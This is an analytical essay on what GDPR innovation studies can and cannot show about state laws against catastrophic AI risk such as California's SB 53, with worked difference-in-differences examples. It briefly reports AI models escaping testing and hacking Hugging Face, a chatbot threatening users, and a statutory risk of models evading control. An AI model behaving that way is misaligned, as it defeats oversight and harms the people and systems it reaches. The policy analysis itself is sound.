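# What Studies of Regulation's Average Effect on Innovation Can and Cannot Say About Rules Against Catastrophic AI Risk

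## The studies, the AI laws and the dispute between them

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws meant to prevent catastrophes involving the most advanced AI models. Critics of such laws often point to the record of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed how organisations collect and use personal data since 2018. Economists have compared firms subject to the GDPR with firms that are not, before and after it took effect, and several found that investment and new products fell. Supporters of the AI laws care about whether a disaster becomes less likely, which those economists did not measure. Much of the dispute is about whether evidence of lost investment can settle that question.

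Joshua Levine made the critics' case in *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation*, published in June 2025 by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He counts as a regulation's opportunity cost both the output that firms forgo now and the products that never appear. He calls the GDPR "particularly onerous for startups and new entrants" and also cites the gap between American and European technology. The seven largest US tech firms are together worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU, and in 2023 venture capital investment in US startups was 165 percent greater. He concludes that state and local governments should show restraint. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, told Congress in 2025 that American developers risk being squeezed between European rules and those of states such as California.

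Levine's figures compare Europe and the United States at one moment, and the two differ in many ways besides regulation. Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon were already giants when the GDPR took effect. Critics have better evidence that technology regulation can do economic harm. Janssen and colleagues (2022), whose results the blog Silicon Continent summarises, found that about a third of available apps exited after the GDPR and that the entry of new apps fell by half.

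In Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*, state senator Edly-Allen, who backed the Illinois bill, described it as "putting responsible safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs". If the law is meant to prevent a catastrophe, a count of missing apps is of little use in judging whether it succeeds. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe an "evidence dilemma": lawmakers who act early may entrench bad policy, and lawmakers who wait may leave society exposed to serious harm. They see California's law partly as a way to produce the missing evidence.

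The two camps are less clearly divided than this suggests. OpenAI opposed California's law, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen it, after its own models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It is also possible to accept the GDPR findings without opposing AI rules. The economist Avi Goldfarb told a Canadian parliamentary committee that there was "plenty of evidence" that the GDPR had reduced innovation, but he also spoke well of a Canadian bill on privacy and AI, which he thought less burdensome for small firms (testimony on openparliament.ca).

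### What California's law is aimed at

Senate Bill 53 became law on 29 September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The Act's target is narrower than "harm from AI". Under the statute's text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will "materially contribute" to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

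- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with no meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would, if a human had done it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information a model provides that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than such a model. It also excludes risks from harm that a model and other software cause together, if the model did not contribute materially to the harm.

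Serious injuries count toward the 50, so the common shorthand "more than 50 deaths", which Lawfare also uses, sets the bar too high. The harm must come from a single incident, which excludes most everyday complaints about AI. A chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly bad advice falls outside the definition, however large the total harm. The harm need not be permanent. The statute defines a risk, and a developer can run a catastrophic risk for years without anyone getting hurt. The Act could therefore succeed or fail at its main purpose without any visible event to show which.

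The Act "applies to only a handful of actors", according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have heavier duties, since they must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report when they release a model and notify the state of critical safety incidents.

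This narrow coverage weakens the comparison with the GDPR for now. Levine complains that the GDPR burdens startups and newcomers, while the California legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A critic can answer that the thresholds may change, so the costs may not stay with a handful of rich firms. In the same findings, the legislature warned that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation may then be necessary. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

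New York's amended law (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) and Illinois's SB 315 have nearly the same definition and thresholds and take effect in January 2027, but Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The EU AI Act's *Article 55* puts duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a broader term that includes effects on fundamental rights. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

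### Averages, expected losses and when to judge

Suppose a commute takes 35 minutes on nineteen days out of twenty and three hours on the twentieth, when the bridge closes. The average is about 42 minutes, which matches none of the days. Statisticians call the rare extreme outcomes the tail of a distribution, and tail risk is the chance of an outcome that is very unlikely and very bad compared with the usual ones. Suppose another road takes 37 minutes and has no bridge. Someone who timed both roads for one working week would probably find only that the second road is two minutes slower, because about three weeks in four contain no closure. Over enough weeks, the averages would show that the second road is faster. That would take some months for a one-in-twenty event, and may take longer than anybody has for a much rarer one.

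The average effect of a law, in the economists' sense, is the mean change that the law causes in some measured outcome across the firms or markets in a study. In the GDPR research, that outcome is something like apps or venture funding. There are two problems with applying such an average to a disaster: the disaster is rare, and it is a different kind of thing from what the study counted. The commuter doesn't face the second problem, because all the outcomes are measured in minutes. For the GDPR research, a larger sample of apps would not solve it.

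To compare a rare large harm with a frequent small cost, economists usually begin with expected loss, which is the probability of a loss times its size:

expected loss = p × L

If several different losses are possible, one adds up the products. A house worth $300,000 with a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down in a given year carries an expected loss of $300 a year. New wiring that halves the chance is worth $150 a year on this measure, and it is worth that in the years without a fire too. (Most owners would pay more than $300 to insure the house, which is a hint that expected loss leaves out something people care about.)

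A safety rule's benefit has the same form. Write p₀ and L₀ for the probability and size of the loss without the rule, and p₁ and L₁ for the same quantities with it:

benefit = p₀L₀ − p₁L₁

If a disaster would cause $1 billion in property damage, the threshold in SB 53, a rule that lowered its yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would be worth $1 million a year, before counting any deaths. These percentages are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones, which is most of the difficulty in valuing such a rule.

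Harms also differ in whether they can be reversed. An outcome is irreversible if no later decision can undo it at any realistic cost. Some AI disasters would be partly reversible. Money can repair much of a billion-dollar property loss, for example, though the loss would still meet California's definition. Regulation can also cause irreversible harm, even though a legislature can repeal a law. Levine warns that impulsive AI rules could obstruct a life-saving therapy, and amending the law later would not help patients who had already died waiting for it.

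Then there is the question of when to judge. A person who takes an umbrella on a 70 percent forecast of rain has made a sensible choice even if the day stays dry. At breakfast the choice can only be judged by the forecast; by bedtime the weather is known, and it is easy to mistake the weather for a verdict on the choice. Economists call an assessment before the effects are known *ex ante* and one afterwards *ex post*. (Levine uses "ex ante" for something else, rules that impose duties before any harm has occurred. The GDPR is a rule of that sort, and economists have still evaluated it ex post.)

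The GDPR studies all measured what changed after the law took effect. Someone may be able to do the same for the costs of SB 53 in a few years, although a handful of companies is a poor sample. The benefits are harder to measure. Five years without a catastrophe are what one would expect if the law worked, but also if the danger had been small all along, or if it was real and everyone got lucky. Those years therefore wouldn't prove either that the law succeeded or that it was pointless.

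### The claim to be tested

With these terms the disagreement fits on one line. Leaving aside side effects such as greater public trust, the net benefit of a safety rule is

net benefit = (p₀L₀ − p₁L₁) − C

where C is everything the rule costs, lost innovation included. A study of a law's average effect on innovation estimates part of C. The bracket is the reduction in expected loss, and it is the reason for having a law like SB 53 in the first place.

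The claim to be tested is that even an accurate estimate of a law's average effect on innovation cannot by itself show whether a rule against catastrophic risk does more good than harm, because the estimate leaves out the risk of catastrophe, which the rule is meant to reduce.

This is compatible with the cost studies being correct, the costs of AI laws being large, and SB 53 being a bad law. It also gives supporters no number for the bracket. A supporter who treats the bracket as obviously huge has the same gap in their argument as a critic who treats it as zero.

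One of a critic's two serious objections is that the rule's reduction in expected loss is small enough to ignore. A rule cannot remove more expected loss than exists without it, so if that loss, p₀L₀, is less than the rule's cost, C, the rule fails however well it works. The logic is sound, but the critic needs evidence about the size of p₀L₀, and data on European apps and venture capital don't provide it.

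The other way is a bigger problem for the claim because it denies that the bracket and C are separate. Suppose slowing AI development in one place also delays tools that defend against cyberattacks, or hands the lead to less careful developers. Then p₁ might be higher than p₀, and a measured drop in innovation would be a reason to worry about disasters as well as growth. Thierer's warning that overregulation would undercut American efforts to stay ahead of China can be read this way, though he was talking more about competition than accidents. Someone would have to establish the link between innovation and disaster risk for frontier AI in particular, since the number of new phone apps could have fallen after a privacy law without any effect on frontier AI.

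## What a before-and-after comparison of regulated firms measures

The American lead in technology began before the GDPR, so economists studying the regulation compare changes instead of levels. They usually use difference-in-differences, which estimates a law's effect as the change in the regulated group minus the change in a comparison group.

### The calculation

Suppose startups in a regulated region close 100 deals in the year before a law and 105 in the year after, while startups in an unregulated region go from 100 to 120. With R for the regulated region and U for the unregulated one:

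effect = (R after − R before) − (U after − U before) = (105 − 100) − (120 − 100) = −15

The estimate is negative even though deals rose in the regulated region. The method assumes that without the law the region would also have reached 120. It reached 105, which is 12.5 percent lower. A headline would probably read "law cuts deals by 12.5 percent", and many readers would take that to mean that deals fell.

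Researchers usually do this subtraction with a regression, which lets them use many places and months at once. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, modelled the monthly number of deals in EU countries and US states roughly like this:

expected deals = exp(αₛ + αₜ + δX + β₁ · EU · Enacted + β₂ · EU · In force)

αₛ accounts for lasting differences between places, αₜ accounts for changes that affected all places in a given month, and X stands for local economic conditions such as unemployment. "EU" equals 1 for European countries and 0 for American states. "Enacted" equals 1 from April 2016, when the EU adopted the GDPR, until it took effect in May 2018, and "In force" equals 1 after that. The estimate of interest is β₂, which exp(β₂) − 1 converts to a percentage. In the invented example, β₂ would be ln(105/100) − ln(120/100),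 or about −0.134, which converts to the same 12.5 percent shortfall.

### What has to hold

The subtraction isolates the law's effect only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the law, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Researchers can't check this directly, because they can't observe Europe without the GDPR, so they check whether the groups moved together beforehand. Jia and colleagues saw no divergence between EU and US deals until about the time the GDPR took effect. That is reassuring, but another event could still bias the estimate if it affected the two groups differently at about the same time. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) considers several candidates, including the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data, which broke in March 2018.

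Trends that are parallel in number of deals may not be parallel in percentage terms. If the regulated region had also started at 50 deals, adding the other region's increase of 20 would take it to 70, while matching its 20 percent growth would take it to 60. If the actual figure were 65, the researcher would estimate a loss of 5 deals under the first assumption and a gain of 5 under the second.

The method also assumes that nobody reacted to the law early, but investors had two years' notice of the GDPR. If they had already dropped some European deals in 2017, the "before" figure would be too low and the estimate would understate the damage. If they had rushed to close deals before the deadline, the estimate would overstate the damage. The separate "Enacted" term is one way to deal with this.

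Finally, the law must not affect the comparison group. Suppose the law in the example only pushed some deals abroad, and each region would have closed 112.5 deals without it. If 7.5 deals moved, the regulated region closed 105 and the other closed 120. The formula still gives −15, although the law did not change the combined total of 225 deals.

Even when all of this holds, the result is an average effect for the units, outcome and period studied. An estimate of the effect on startup deals in the first year does not directly measure the effect on large firms, on products, or in the fifth year.

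### Venture deals

The GDPR estimate closest to the invented example comes from Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, who found that the monthly number of EU venture deals fell 26.1 percent relative to American ones. They used data from January 2014 to April 2019 from two commercial databases, Crunchbase and VentureXpert, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results.

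The 26.1 percent reduction is an average of quite different effects. The reduction was about 31 percent for ventures that depended more on data and 34 percent for early-stage deals. It was also larger in the first six months than in the next six. The data end less than a year after the GDPR took effect, so they can't show whether investment later recovered. The abstract of the published article, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, reports "considerably lesser effects" between enactment and rollout, but INFORMS notes that deals for consumer-facing ventures had already fallen significantly before rollout.

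An earlier draft, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman 2018), estimated a smaller reduction in weekly deals, 17.6 percent. It used Crunchbase data from July 2017 to September 2018, which included only about four months of the GDPR. Its "before" period started more than a year after the law was enacted, so any earlier drop in investment was already part of the baseline. The same team therefore got 17.6 and 26.1 percent for the same law, and neither figure need be a mistake.

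Spillover is a harder problem for these estimates. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (2021), Jia, Jin and Wagman's summary of their work, reported that deals from foreign investors fell by 22.2 percent relative to US ventures, against 12.1 percent for domestic investors. Some of that foreign money may have stayed in the investors' home countries. In the 2025 data, deals involving only US investors became more common in the US while they declined in the EU. Jia and colleagues noted in 2021 that a country that exports capital may keep more of it when another country tightens its rules. They compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country may be better off with lax rules even if everyone would gain from strict ones. Europe can reasonably count a deal that moved to the US as lost, but for the world as a whole it is mostly a transfer. The 26.1 percent figure does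 not separate deals that moved from deals that were lost altogether.

The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because American firms with European customers must obey the GDPR too. To the extent that the GDPR held back the American comparison group, the estimates understate its effect. *Regulating data* (Motoki and Pinto, 2025) found that US firms exposed to the GDPR lost 0.7 to 1.1 percent of their market value in one week relative to unexposed ones. It is not obvious which bias is larger.

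The 2025 paper on transatlantic investment examined US and EU investors separately, using nearly 98,000 deals from 2014 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the number of EU deals led by US investors fell by 20.63 percent relative to the comparison group, and the amounts invested fell by 13.15 percent. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, publicised the 13.15 percent figure. The corresponding declines for EU investors were 12.98 and 4.5 percent. Neither was statistically significant, meaning that chance variation could plausibly have produced them, but this does not rule out a real pullback by European investors.

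The team has since revised the paper under the same title, with a partly different list of authors and a more demanding design. In the current version, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) use a triple difference, which compares industries that are more and less exposed to data rules within both Europe and the US:

triple difference = (effect in exposed industries) − (effect in less exposed industries)

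Suppose the first term is the −15 from before, and deals in less exposed industries rose from 100 to 112 in Europe and from 100 to 120 in the US, which gives −8. The triple difference is −15 − (−8) = −7. The design is attractive because it removes the effect of a general European slowdown that hit both kinds of industry equally, but it also removes any harm the GDPR did to both equally. And if investors moved money from exposed European industries into less exposed ones, the estimate counts the move twice, once as a loss in the exposed industries and once as a gain in the less exposed ones.

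The headline result is now a 19.2 percent relative decline in financing rounds with US investors and no EU investors in exposed European industries. This does not confirm the earlier, similar figure of 20.63 percent, because it covers a different class of deals and has a different baseline. The 13 percent figure that ITIF cited does not appear in the new abstract. The 2025 version also reported that joint EU–US deals became about 37 percent more likely, partly offsetting the withdrawal. The new abstract puts more weight on US investors' smaller role as leaders and sole backers of deals.

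### Apps

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They found that about a third of available apps exited and that entry fell by half, but these results rest on a before-and-after comparison without a proper comparison group, as they acknowledge. The GDPR covers any firm that handles EU residents' data, and apps disappeared from stores outside Europe too. In the year after it took effect, 42.1 percent of apps by EU developers exited, compared with 37.7 to 50 percent for six distant countries, including Japan, India and Israel. A researcher who used those countries as the comparison group could have concluded that the GDPR had little effect on exit, or even that it reduced exit.

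Other evidence makes a fairly convincing case that the GDPR caused apps to exit. About 100,000 apps had been exiting each quarter, but 600,000 exited in the second quarter of 2018. Apps that asked for privacy-sensitive permissions were about twice as likely to exit within a quarter as apps that asked for none (29.7 versus 15.6 percent). Google also purged apps for privacy violations, but at other times. Of 650 German developers who answered a survey, one in seven reported removing an app because of the new requirements and costs.

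The fall in entry, which Janßen and colleagues estimate at 47.2 percent, is harder to attribute to the law because it began before the law took effect, on Apple's store as well as Google's. They expected this early decline because developers who foresee costs will cancel projects in advance. If developers were running out of new app ideas, the data would look much the same, though that wouldn't explain the spike in exits.

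They also estimate that the GDPR reduces consumer surplus, the value that users get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32 percent. They calculated this loss, rather than observing it, using a structural model, a set of equations for how users choose among apps and how developers decide whether to launch one. They estimated from the data how readily users substitute one app for another, then compared the pre-GDPR selection with a hypothetical long-run selection containing 47.2 percent fewer apps.

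The estimated loss of a third of consumer surplus depends on a model, unlike the exit of a third of apps, which was counted directly. The apps that exited accounted for only about 3.3 percent of usage, so most of the modelled loss must come from good apps that were never launched. If developers can tell in advance which apps will succeed, they cancel the ones that would fail, and users lose little. The baseline model assumes that they can't, and removes apps at random. Usage of the smaller post-GDPR cohorts fell by 45.3 percent relative to the size of the market, almost as much as entry, which gives this assumption some support. But the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, somewhat less than entry, and Janßen and colleagues accept that this suggests some predictability. They also had to infer usage from the number of user ratings.

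### Patents

Tomić and Dragičević (2026) reach a much more favourable conclusion in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a discussion paper that the London School of Economics published in July. They counted applications at the European Patent Office in the fields closest to three EU initiatives: the GDPR, the Green Deal on climate, and the AI Act. They also counted what they regard as high-quality patents, meaning those with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three. The table shows the growth in both counts from the years before each initiative to the years after.

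| Initiative and field | EU | US | Rest of world | EU, high quality | US, high quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: computer security and cryptography | +22.6% | +47.4% | +40.4% | +70.9% | +44.2% |
| Green Deal: climate technology | +20.2% | +3.2% | +24.7% | +20.5% | +8.2% |
| AI Act: core AI | +97.9% | +78.6% | +102.3% | +126.7% | +104.9% |

Tomić and Dragičević stress that none of the three regulations was followed by an absolute decline. The lack of a decline is a weak test, since deals did not decline in the invented example either. On the difference-in-differences measure, EU privacy patents fell about 25 percentage points behind American ones after the GDPR. In the other two fields, the EU outgrew the US but trailed the rest of the world, so whether the effect is positive or negative depends on the comparison group.

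The quality filter reverses the GDPR result. The paper attributes the American lead in the unfiltered data to low-quality domestic filings, which is odd because every American application in the data was filed in Europe. The filter also favours collaboration across national borders, so a team from Germany, France and Belgium passes it while a team from California, Texas and New York does not. Growth in European partnerships could therefore look like growth in quality.

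To get a better comparison group, the study also used a "synthetic EU", a weighted mix of countries chosen to match the EU's record before the law. After the GDPR, the share of patents in privacy technology was 4.6 percentage points lower in the real EU than in the synthetic one. When the study repeated this procedure for each of the eleven candidate comparison countries, the EU's drop ranked third of twelve, a p-value of 0.25. The data are therefore compatible with both some harm and no harm.

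The AI Act result is the least informative of the three. Its "after" period is only 2021, when the Commission had proposed the Act but the EU was still three years from adopting it, so the result can't show how compliance affects innovation. The paper's own checks suggest that regulated and comparison firms may have been on different trends before the GDPR, and they show signs that firms anticipated the AI Act. EU subsidies for green technology and AI were also so closely correlated with the rules (above 0.95) that Tomić and Dragičević treat the results in those two areas as the combined effect of rules and subsidies.

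They also estimate that regulation accounts for only about 2 percent of the gap between the EU and the US in research spending. That estimate comes from a regression across 33 countries using a general index of product market regulation, not from a before-and-after comparison of the three initiatives. The shares the regression assigns to the six factors add up to more than 150 percent. The estimate is a reason to doubt that regulation explains most of Europe's lag, but it doesn't measure the effect of the GDPR.

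### Share prices

An event study uses share prices to measure investors' reaction to news within days. The researcher estimates what a firm's shares would have earned without the news, usually from the movement of the whole market, and treats the difference from the actual return as that reaction. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper from August, applies this method to the Commission's proposal of the AI Act in April 2021. Firms that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster hiring for AI jobs earned higher returns around the announcement, and the effect was stronger for firms with prior compliance experience. The proposed explanation is that knowing how to operate under EU rules is valuable when new rules arrive.

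Because this comparison is between firms, it doesn't show whether the proposal was good or bad for firms on average. The pattern would be the same if every firm's shares had fallen and those of well-embedded firms had fallen least. The embedded firms' gains may also have come from other firms' losses, since the embedded firms went on to earn a larger proportion of their revenue in the EU when their peers were less embedded. Startups without listed shares are missing from the comparison. Investors were also reacting to a draft that did not yet contain the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, the part of the final Act closest to California's law.

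### How the studies can disagree about one law

Studies of the GDPR found that investment fell, apps disappeared, and high-quality privacy patents rose sharply. These findings seem to conflict mostly because the researchers counted different things. A rule with a high fixed cost of compliance is hardest on small newcomers, which Jia and colleagues and Janßen and colleagues studied. The same rule gives firms a reason to buy better security, and Tomić and Dragičević counted patents in computer security and cryptography. An increase in those patents doesn't show that the lost apps had no value to users.

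Established companies may even gain from regulation. *Regulation as opportunity* (2026) finds that large US lenders and payment companies with higher market shares in Europe had larger increases in revenue and operating income after the GDPR. But the exposed firms in Motoki and Pinto's study lost market value. Both findings could be right, because the first study used company accounts from a single industry and the second used share prices across many.

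Two studies contradict each other only if they report incompatible effects on the same outcome, for the same kind of firm, over the same period and against the same comparison group. Few of these studies come close to meeting those conditions. On balance they support the view that the GDPR reduced startup investment and the number of apps, at least in the short run, though the size of the effect is in real doubt. They don't support a single figure for "the effect of regulation on innovation". In 2021 Jia and colleagues wrote, with other privacy laws in mind, that their results are "difficult to generalize" beyond their own statistical framework.

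### What the coefficient leaves out

In the example, −15 reflects every way the law changed the number of deals, including through compliance costs, investors' nervousness, deals that moved abroad, and perhaps some deals that happened because customers trusted the product more. It does not measure what those deals were worth. Estimating the effect on welfare takes further assumptions, and the results can be very imprecise. When Jia and colleagues converted their 2018 estimates into jobs lost at young ventures, they got a range from 3,604 to 29,819.

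The regression also has no term for harm avoided. Its outcome is the number of deals, so preventing a harm can affect β₂ only if that harm would have changed the number of deals in one group more than in the other during the months in the data. A global disaster would not meet that condition because it would strike both groups. In a separate regression on privacy, Janßen and colleagues found that the share of new apps asking for sensitive permissions fell from roughly 50 to 44 percent. That result is not part of their estimate of lost entry, and they describe their welfare figure as a cost for policymakers to weigh against other objectives.

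Suppose two safety laws impose identical paperwork on identical firms, but one halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe and the other doesn't change it. If no catastrophe occurs during the study period and investors care only about the paperwork, both laws produce an estimate of −15.

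## Why costs get measured and benefits do not

Suppose a privacy law costs fifty companies $2 million a year each, or $100 million in total, and prevents fraud that would have cost sixty million people $2 a year each, or $120 million in total. A researcher can probably find the cost in the companies' accounts. The saving may never appear in a study, because nobody records frauds that did not happen and few people would notice $2. Someone who reviewed the literature would find several careful estimates of the cost and might well conclude that the law does harm, even though its benefits exceed its costs by $20 million a year.

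Researchers can measure a rule's costs more easily than its benefits, so the published findings emphasize costs even if every study is sound. This asymmetry of evidence is a different problem from a bad comparison group, because better regressions on the fifty companies would only make the $100 million estimate more precise.

### Where the data come from

Much of the GDPR's cost showed up in records that already existed. Crunchbase lists venture deals, Google's store lists apps, and stock exchanges publish prices every day. These records are available soon after the law takes effect, and each has the firm and date needed for a before-and-after comparison. According to CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a concept paper from the French data protection regulator, marketing researchers have done most of the impact studies and have concentrated on digital business and advertising technology. Those industries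 depend heavily on personal data, so the costs there are unusually high and visible.

The benefits to individuals are "not directly observable in a market", according to CNIL's *The economic impact of GDPR, 5 years on*. People don't buy privacy by the unit, so it has no price. The benefits can also arrive late, since a stolen date of birth is still useful to a fraudster years afterwards. And many of them are events that did not happen. A venture deal that nobody made is also a non-event, but Crunchbase has a fairly full list of the deals that investors did make, so a shortfall is visible. No comparable list exists for the harms of lost privacy. CNIL's *Cybersecurity Economics and the Benefits of GDPR* (2025) cites two estimates of what cybercrime costs France, €2 billion and €119 billion. A law that prevented a tenth of that cost would be worth €200 million or nearly €12 billion, depending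 on the estimate.

A law can also change what gets recorded. The GDPR requires firms to report data breaches, so firms should notice and report more of them, as Johnson (2023) points out in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, a literature review. Suppose firms suffer 100 breaches and report 40 before a law, then suffer 80 and report 60 after it. Breaches have fallen by a fifth, but the official count has risen by half. Measures of cost can be distorted too, because a visitor who refuses consent can disappear from a website's statistics, so recorded traffic may fall further than real traffic.

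### What researchers found when they looked for benefits

Johnson concludes that economists have largely documented harms to firms, and that the smaller number of studies on consumers mostly reflects an "inherent measurement challenge". The few researchers who have measured benefits seem to agree that such studies are rare. Frailey (2024) describes his working paper, *The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data*, as the first to show an unambiguous benefit of the GDPR, which had taken effect more than six years earlier. UEA says a study co-written by Fabio Motoki, who works there, is "thought to be the first" to document potential benefits of such laws.

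Even a benefit that researchers do measure can drop out of sight. The abstract of the app study disposes of the matter in a phrase, "Whatever the privacy benefits of GDPR", and moves on to the cost. Near the end of the paper, however, Janßen and colleagues put a price on one benefit. The average app requested 1.42 privacy-sensitive permissions before the law and 1.32 after it. They assumed that a person uses 45 apps, and took from two earlier studies a value of $0.25 to $2.50 a year for each permission avoided:

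45 × (1.42 − 1.32) × $0.25 = $1.13 per user per year

45 × (1.42 − 1.32) × $2.50 = $11.25 per user per year

They compare this with a loss of $28.74 per user per year from missing apps. The loss is larger, but both numbers are uncertain. Janßen and colleagues say that they do not rely heavily on their dollar value for consumer surplus. If developers can predict an app's success slightly, as the data suggest, the loss of surplus falls from 32 to 17.5 percent, or about $16 per user per year. The benefit estimate covers only permissions, so it omits gains such as better security for data that apps still collect. But it also attributes the whole fall in permissions to the GDPR, although part of that fall continued an earlier trend.

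They also tried to infer the value of privacy from users' choices, and found that users seemed to prefer apps that requested more permissions. Perhaps users don't mind granting permissions, or perhaps apps with more features need more of them. These explanations are hard to distinguish with the model.

Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, applied difference-in-differences to a benefit. They counted trackers, the pieces of software that record what visitors do, on 294 websites from May 2017 to December 2019. The average rose from 16.6 to 22.8 on websites subject to the GDPR and from 9.3 to 19.4 on the others:

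effect = (22.8 − 16.6) − (19.4 − 9.3) = −3.9 trackers per website

That is about 15 percent fewer than the regulated sites would otherwise have had, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.8 to 7.1 fewer.

The estimate depends heavily on the parallel-trends assumption. If the regulated sites would have matched the other group's growth of 109 percent, instead of its increase of 10.1 trackers, they would have reached about 35, and the reduction would be 12 trackers. But the unregulated sites started with far fewer trackers and may have been catching up, in which case even 3.9 overstates the reduction. The value of the reduction is also hard to judge. Miller and colleagues found that it was concentrated in trackers that collect and share personal data, which is encouraging, but a visitor who encounters 23 trackers instead of 27 may not have much more privacy. According to *Global Web, Local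 Privacy* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, the industry's overall structure is largely unaffected, and the GDPR may have concentrated the industry in fewer, larger companies.

Frailey used data from the security company SpyCloud on packages of stolen data that criminals trade online. Relative to other countries, the number of packages from countries under the GDPR fell by about 60 percent, but he found no statistically significant change in the total number of records. The packages had become nearly 70 percent larger in the long run. He suggests that the law made small organisations less worth hacking, so that larger ones made up more of the remaining thefts. "Unambiguous" seems too strong a word for this benefit, and Frailey himself says it is unclear how much individuals gain if as many records are in circulation as before. (Taken at face value, 60 percent fewer packages that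 are 70 percent larger would mean about a third fewer records, so the data may be too noisy to show a real fall.)

Motoki's study, which also found a loss of market value, suggests that the GDPR reduced breaches. UEA reports that US firms subject to the law became less likely to report a breach after enforcement began. Because the law requires more reporting, a fall in reports is stronger evidence of fewer breaches than it would otherwise be, unless fear of fines kept some firms from reporting.

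CNIL estimated that the GDPR's duty to tell people about data breaches had saved between €585 million and €1.4 billion in the EU by reducing identity theft. Two studies had found reductions of 2.5 and 6.1 percent under such rules, and CNIL combined reductions like these with survey data on what identity theft costs. It attributes 82 percent of the saving to companies, so the benefits of privacy law are not all scattered among individuals. The estimate covers only one crime and one duty, so the full benefit could be larger. But CNIL enforces the GDPR, and it took the percentages from earlier research instead of measuring the GDPR's own effect on identity theft. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (2024) cites Telang, who saw little empirical evidence for or against the effectiveness of disclosure laws.

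Gilman and Wagman (2023), in *The Law and Economics of Privacy*, conclude that the evidence of benefits "remains slight" and that the observed costs suggest caution about one-size-fits-all regulation. (Wagman also co-wrote the venture-deal studies.) They are right about the evidence, and the costs are a reason to design rules carefully. But costs are easier to observe than benefits, so observing many costs and few benefits supports caution less than it seems to.

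### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

A similar problem in AI policy has led to an argument about how much evidence a legislature should need before it acts. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, wrote that for "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They worried that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They asked in particular for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

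Newsom vetoed the bill days later. He wrote in his veto message that the approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had told him there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, took the sudden popularity of such language to imply that if no evidence yet shows that models might pose catastrophic risks, "evidence-based" policy should leave those risks alone until more is known.

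Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence is itself skewed. Researchers learn most about what is easy to measure. They can readily detect a language model that insults an ethnic group, but subtler prejudices can persist in models that have learned not to be openly offensive. Effects on society are even harder to study because laboratories don't reproduce real-world conditions well. The evidence is also skewed towards dangers that have a precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the disaster of 1986, and engineers discounted warnings about the tenth partly because of that record. Companies also control some of the evidence. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Casper and colleagues argue that if lawmakers wait for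 strong evidence, they will systematically neglect the risks that are hardest to study, which are not necessarily the smallest.

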